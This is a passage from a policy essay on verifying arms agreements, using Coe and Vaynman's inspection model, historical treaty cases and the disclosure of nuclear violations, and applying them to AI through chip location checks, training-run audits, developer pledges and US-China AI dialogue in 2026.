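The left side is the reward the state expects to lose by cheating, and the right side is what it expects to gain. Closer inspection raises τ, but if it also reveals military secrets, the inspected state would do worse in a war and the watching state would do better. The security requirement fails when the values of the two states' best ways of abandoning the agreement add up to more than the agreement is worth.

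This example applies Coe and Vaynman's conditions to invented numbers. The dispute is worth 10 in total. A war without inspections would leave the watching state with 5 and the other state with 3.5, while having the weapon would be worth 8.5 to the other state. Secret work reduces that state's payoff by 0.1 per period and has a 20% chance of success, and δ is 0.9. Spying alone detects the work 20% of the time, which is too little for an agreement. Inspections detect it more often, but they also reveal secrets, and whatever the watching state gains from those secrets, the other state loses.

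| Gain to the watching state in a war for every 10 points of extra detection | Detection rates at which an agreement works |
|---|---|
| None | 49% or higher |
| 0.10 | 55% to 81% |
| 0.15 | 59% to 61% |
| 0.20 | None |

If inspections reveal few secrets, negotiators can choose from a wide range of inspection levels that satisfy both states. When the measure of how much inspections reveal reaches 0.15, that range is very narrow, and at 0.20 no level of inspection satisfies both. A state that refuses inspectors may therefore be hiding only its defenses.

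Coe and Vaynman think this happened in Iraq, where Saddam Hussein feared the inspections because the United States was trying to overthrow him at the same time. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had concealed the weapons programs was also in charge of his personal security, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of giving the inspectors what they wanted. American investigators believed that he stayed evasive partly to keep Iran uncertain about his weapons, but Coe and Vaynman follow the political scientist Gregory Koblentz, who found no evidence for that theory and a good deal against it.

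The Washington Naval Treaty needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could keep track. Limits on aircraft were harder to check because factories could switch quickly from civilian planes to bombers. Britain opposed the inspections these limits would have required, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried about exposing the "bareness of the cupboard". Revealing the shortages could have encouraged an enemy, and France might have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

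Negotiators can sometimes limit what an inspection reveals. During the first talks on the INF Treaty, the United States proposed visits to any missile site at any time, then realized that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors in its own factories on those terms. It later proposed inspecting a single production site, using a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving the factory was banned without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that their military opposed inspections mainly to hide its waste and incompetence.

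The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is at least common. But Coe and Vaynman chose the settings themselves, and had to judge after the fact how dangerous each government thought inspections were. They also assume in their model that monitoring never produces false alarms, but acknowledge that frequent ones would make agreements harder to sustain, because a state could comply and still be punished.

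### Why a government may hide a rival's violation

A government that discovers a violation has to decide whether to disclose it. Coe and Vaynman cite work on this dilemma by the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson. Publishing the evidence can make the next violation harder to detect. It can also weaken other states' reasons to comply, so if the original violator won't stop, disclosure may only lead more states to break the rule. Neighbors who learn of a secret weapon may want one for protection, and distant countries may conclude that the rule is weaker than they thought and that they would face little punishment for breaking it.

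Declassified documents show that by 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had nuclear weapons and that they could not make it give them up. They feared that if this became public, Arab states would seek Soviet nuclear protection and other countries would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself." Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed that year to keep the weapons secret.

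When the United States discovered a South Korean nuclear weapons program in 1975, it consulted possible suppliers of nuclear technology, leaked the story to newspapers and threatened to cut loans and military aid. South Korea depended on American protection, and it suspended the program in December 1976.

The United States followed the same pattern with thirteen secret nuclear programs, counting Iraq's before and after 1990 as two. It hid what it knew about Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and pre-1990 Iraq, where it thought the violator was unlikely to stop and other countries were likely to follow. It shared what it knew in the other eight cases, where it expected either that pressure would work or that few countries would react. Loyalty to allies is a weaker explanation, since the United States kept quiet about India and Iraq, which were not allies, and shared what it knew about South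 Korea, which was. But the fit is less striking than it looks, because anyone sorting the cases has to judge what officials expected from the same documents.

Concealment is harmful because countries that suspect one hidden violation may suspect others. NIPP (2026), an American defense think tank, argues that Washington avoids confronting violators to protect the arms control process, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped, which can damage American security. Daxecker found that publicity is also dangerous when credible observers expose election fraud.

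A government can also share evidence without publishing it. Carnegie and Carson argue in *Secrets in Global Governance* that governments and companies that fear exposing their sources or commercial secrets disclose more to an international organization that can keep their evidence confidential. In the distillation dispute, such a body could compare Anthropic's account records with Moonshot's training data and announce only whether they matched. Both governments would first have to trust the body and agree on what it was looking for.

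### When a state reveals its own hidden strength

States sometimes reveal a secret weapon to deter a rival or impress an ally. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long (2020) find that states are more likely to do this when they could duplicate the capability and when the rival may be unable to counter it.

*Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) gives examples from the Cold War. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines, but it kept this secret because the Soviet Union could have responded by building quieter ones. A spy ring gave the secret away, and the United States took years to recover some of the ability. But after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, the United States released intercepted Soviet radio messages to prove that Moscow was lying. It could risk this disclosure because it had other ways of listening and the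 Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist expensive changes.

Holmes (2020) points out in *Article Review 145* that a state can show what a weapon does while hiding how it works. OpenAI did something similar when it published mathematical proofs by an unreleased model.

To prove that an AI model can break into a particular system, its owner may have to reveal the software flaw the model found, and the rival can then repair it.

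Green and Long focus mainly on political advantage, which is different from calming a rival. A demonstration can remove uncertainty and still increase fear, as Sputnik did.

### What inspectors could check in AI

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from the problem that states want to limit military technology while keeping its civilian uses. AI developers can use the same chips to serve customers or to train a more powerful model, so inspectors would have to check what the chips are doing as well as where they are.

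| What inspectors would check | What they could learn | What might leak |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a country has, and roughly where | Targets for sabotage |
| Data centers | Whether a site's equipment matches its owner's declaration | Security arrangements and customers' identities |
| Training runs | Whether a developer stayed within an agreed limit | Training data and methods |
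| Unreleased models | What a developer's best systems can do | The size of its lead, and the models' weaknesses |

A large data center, like a battleship, is hard to hide during construction, because satellites can spot it. Chips are small and portable, but inspectors could check a chip's location by timing its reply to a trusted computer. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the computer. The method works only if the chip can prove its identity, and it doesn't show what the chip is being used for.

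To check a training run, inspectors could ask the developer to save copies of the model at regular intervals and hand over a digital fingerprint of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy. Later, they would rerun randomly chosen segments and compare the results with the saved copies, allowing for small differences between computers. If they reran 5% of the segments and the developer had falsified 50, they would have about a 92% chance of catching at least one.

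Rerunning a segment of a training run requires the developer's training data and methods, which are among its most valuable secrets. A sealed computer could rerun the segment and report only whether the results matched, like the sensor proposed for the INF Treaty. But each side might suspect the other of tampering with it. The check would also miss any training on undeclared chips, so inspectors would need a reliable count of chips. The United States and China have not agreed to any such system.

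Testing unreleased models would address rivals' fears most directly, because it measures the capability they worry about. But it would also reveal the most information, and a developer could still hide its best model from the testers.

Who carries out these checks matters as much as the method. A government can inspect its own companies, but a rival has little reason to believe its reports. The rival may believe its own inspectors, but they could steal what they see. Coe and Vaynman suggest a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying, though they warn that a government could infiltrate it, as the CIA reportedly did in Iraq. Infiltration might be worse in AI because a spy who copies a model's weights has the finished model, while one who visits a missile factory still has to build the missile.

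AI is a difficult case by Coe and Vaynman's criteria, because military use is hard to tell from civilian use and many secrets are stored in the places that inspectors would visit. But private companies own much of the equipment, so inspectors could check a commercial data center without entering a military base. Some limits are also easier to verify than others. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a complete ban, because one hidden weapon would matter less. Similarly, a cap on computing power that leaves both sides with strong models would be easier for governments to check than a halt just before a decisive breakthrough.

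### What American developers have promised

An arrangement that reveals unreleased progress could reduce rivals' fear. To deal with grievance, it would also have to say what counts as a violation and give the parties somewhere to complain before they retaliate, as Kenya's Supreme Court did for Odinga. The main arrangements of 2026 compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Does it reveal unreleased progress? | Does it define a violation? | Does it offer a forum short of retaliation? |
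|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded outside evaluators | Yes, to the evaluators | No | No |
| White House accord | Possibly, to auditors | Only for a company's own controls | Very little |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel | Perhaps, after an incident | No | Yes, but nobody can give a ruling |

In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. He committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei also called for the industry to coordinate its pace and for countries to cooperate, neither of which a company can bring about alone.

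Evaluators inside a company could learn about a model months before its competitors did. In Fudenberg and Koh's Proposition 4, restraint can depend on rivals seeing each other's progress soon enough, so prompt reports could make a slowdown easier to sustain. But the reports would have to reach those rivals. Telling only the company being evaluated would not inform its competitors, nor would telling only the US government inform China.

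The evaluators could protect a company's methods by reporting only how far its best internal model exceeds its public ones. A large gap might still alarm a rival. The pledges concern access and do not limit capability, so a two-year lead would not violate them. If several developers accept evaluators, rivals may also become suspicious of those that refuse.

On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to AP, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

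The accord is better for showing that a company follows its own safety procedures than for showing how far ahead it is. An auditor can confirm that a company restricts access to a powerful model without revealing what the model can do. California's law has a similar limit, since developers send their assessments of internal risks to the state in confidence. The accord may give the government someone to question when a company breaks its word, but it does little to help a competitor that complains of secret progress or copying. China is not a party to it.

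### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and in September 2026 they took up the subject in their trade talks. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry as saying on September 24 that a recent round of those talks, in the United States, included their first dialogue on AI.

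Two days later, after Xi's visit to Washington, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that China and the United States would set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Xinhua announcement still called it artificial intelligence.

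In a November speech, Bessent said the incident channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. According to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could help both sides test their models better, but it would not necessarily show either side the other's test results.

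Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese government said they had pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

The two sides described the AI discussion differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not take major military action on its own. Xinhua instead reported a broader proposal by Xi, who told Trump that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control.

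Even if both governments accept Bessent's version of the promise, compliance would be hard to verify. An outsider who sees a missile launch usually can't tell whether a person made the decision. The promise also covers only how armies use AI, so a country could keep it while hiding a much stronger model or copying a competitor's.

Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that at least minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what these would involve, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to the Romanian news report *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*. In his speech to the Asia-Pacific summit, he rejected any global regulation that would control or restrain AI, as Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* reports. He could still accept a bilateral agreement with China, but an international inspection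 agency seems unlikely while he holds that view.

The incident channel could be useful even without definitions. In RAND's exercise about an AI cyberattack that no government had ordered, players most needed to know who was responsible. A quick message from Beijing or Washington admitting that it had lost control of a system might stop the other from treating the attack as deliberate, if the other believed it. But the message would reveal a weakness, and perhaps a secret model, so a government might delay sending it.

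The channel might also fail during a dispute. Beijing suspended a hotline with the United States in August 2022 after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. In November 2023, the countries agreed to restore it, but they used it little afterward, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. Their defense officials held the first meeting of a new working group on crisis communication on November 2 and 3, 2026. The Pentagon gave no details of any specific agreement.

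The dialogue has had limited success so far as a place to raise complaints. The July talks on distillation ended without a concrete commitment, and the chip rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. The dialogue may have encouraged China to hold back its threatened countermeasures, but so may China's wish to preserve the trade truce. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders expected to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.
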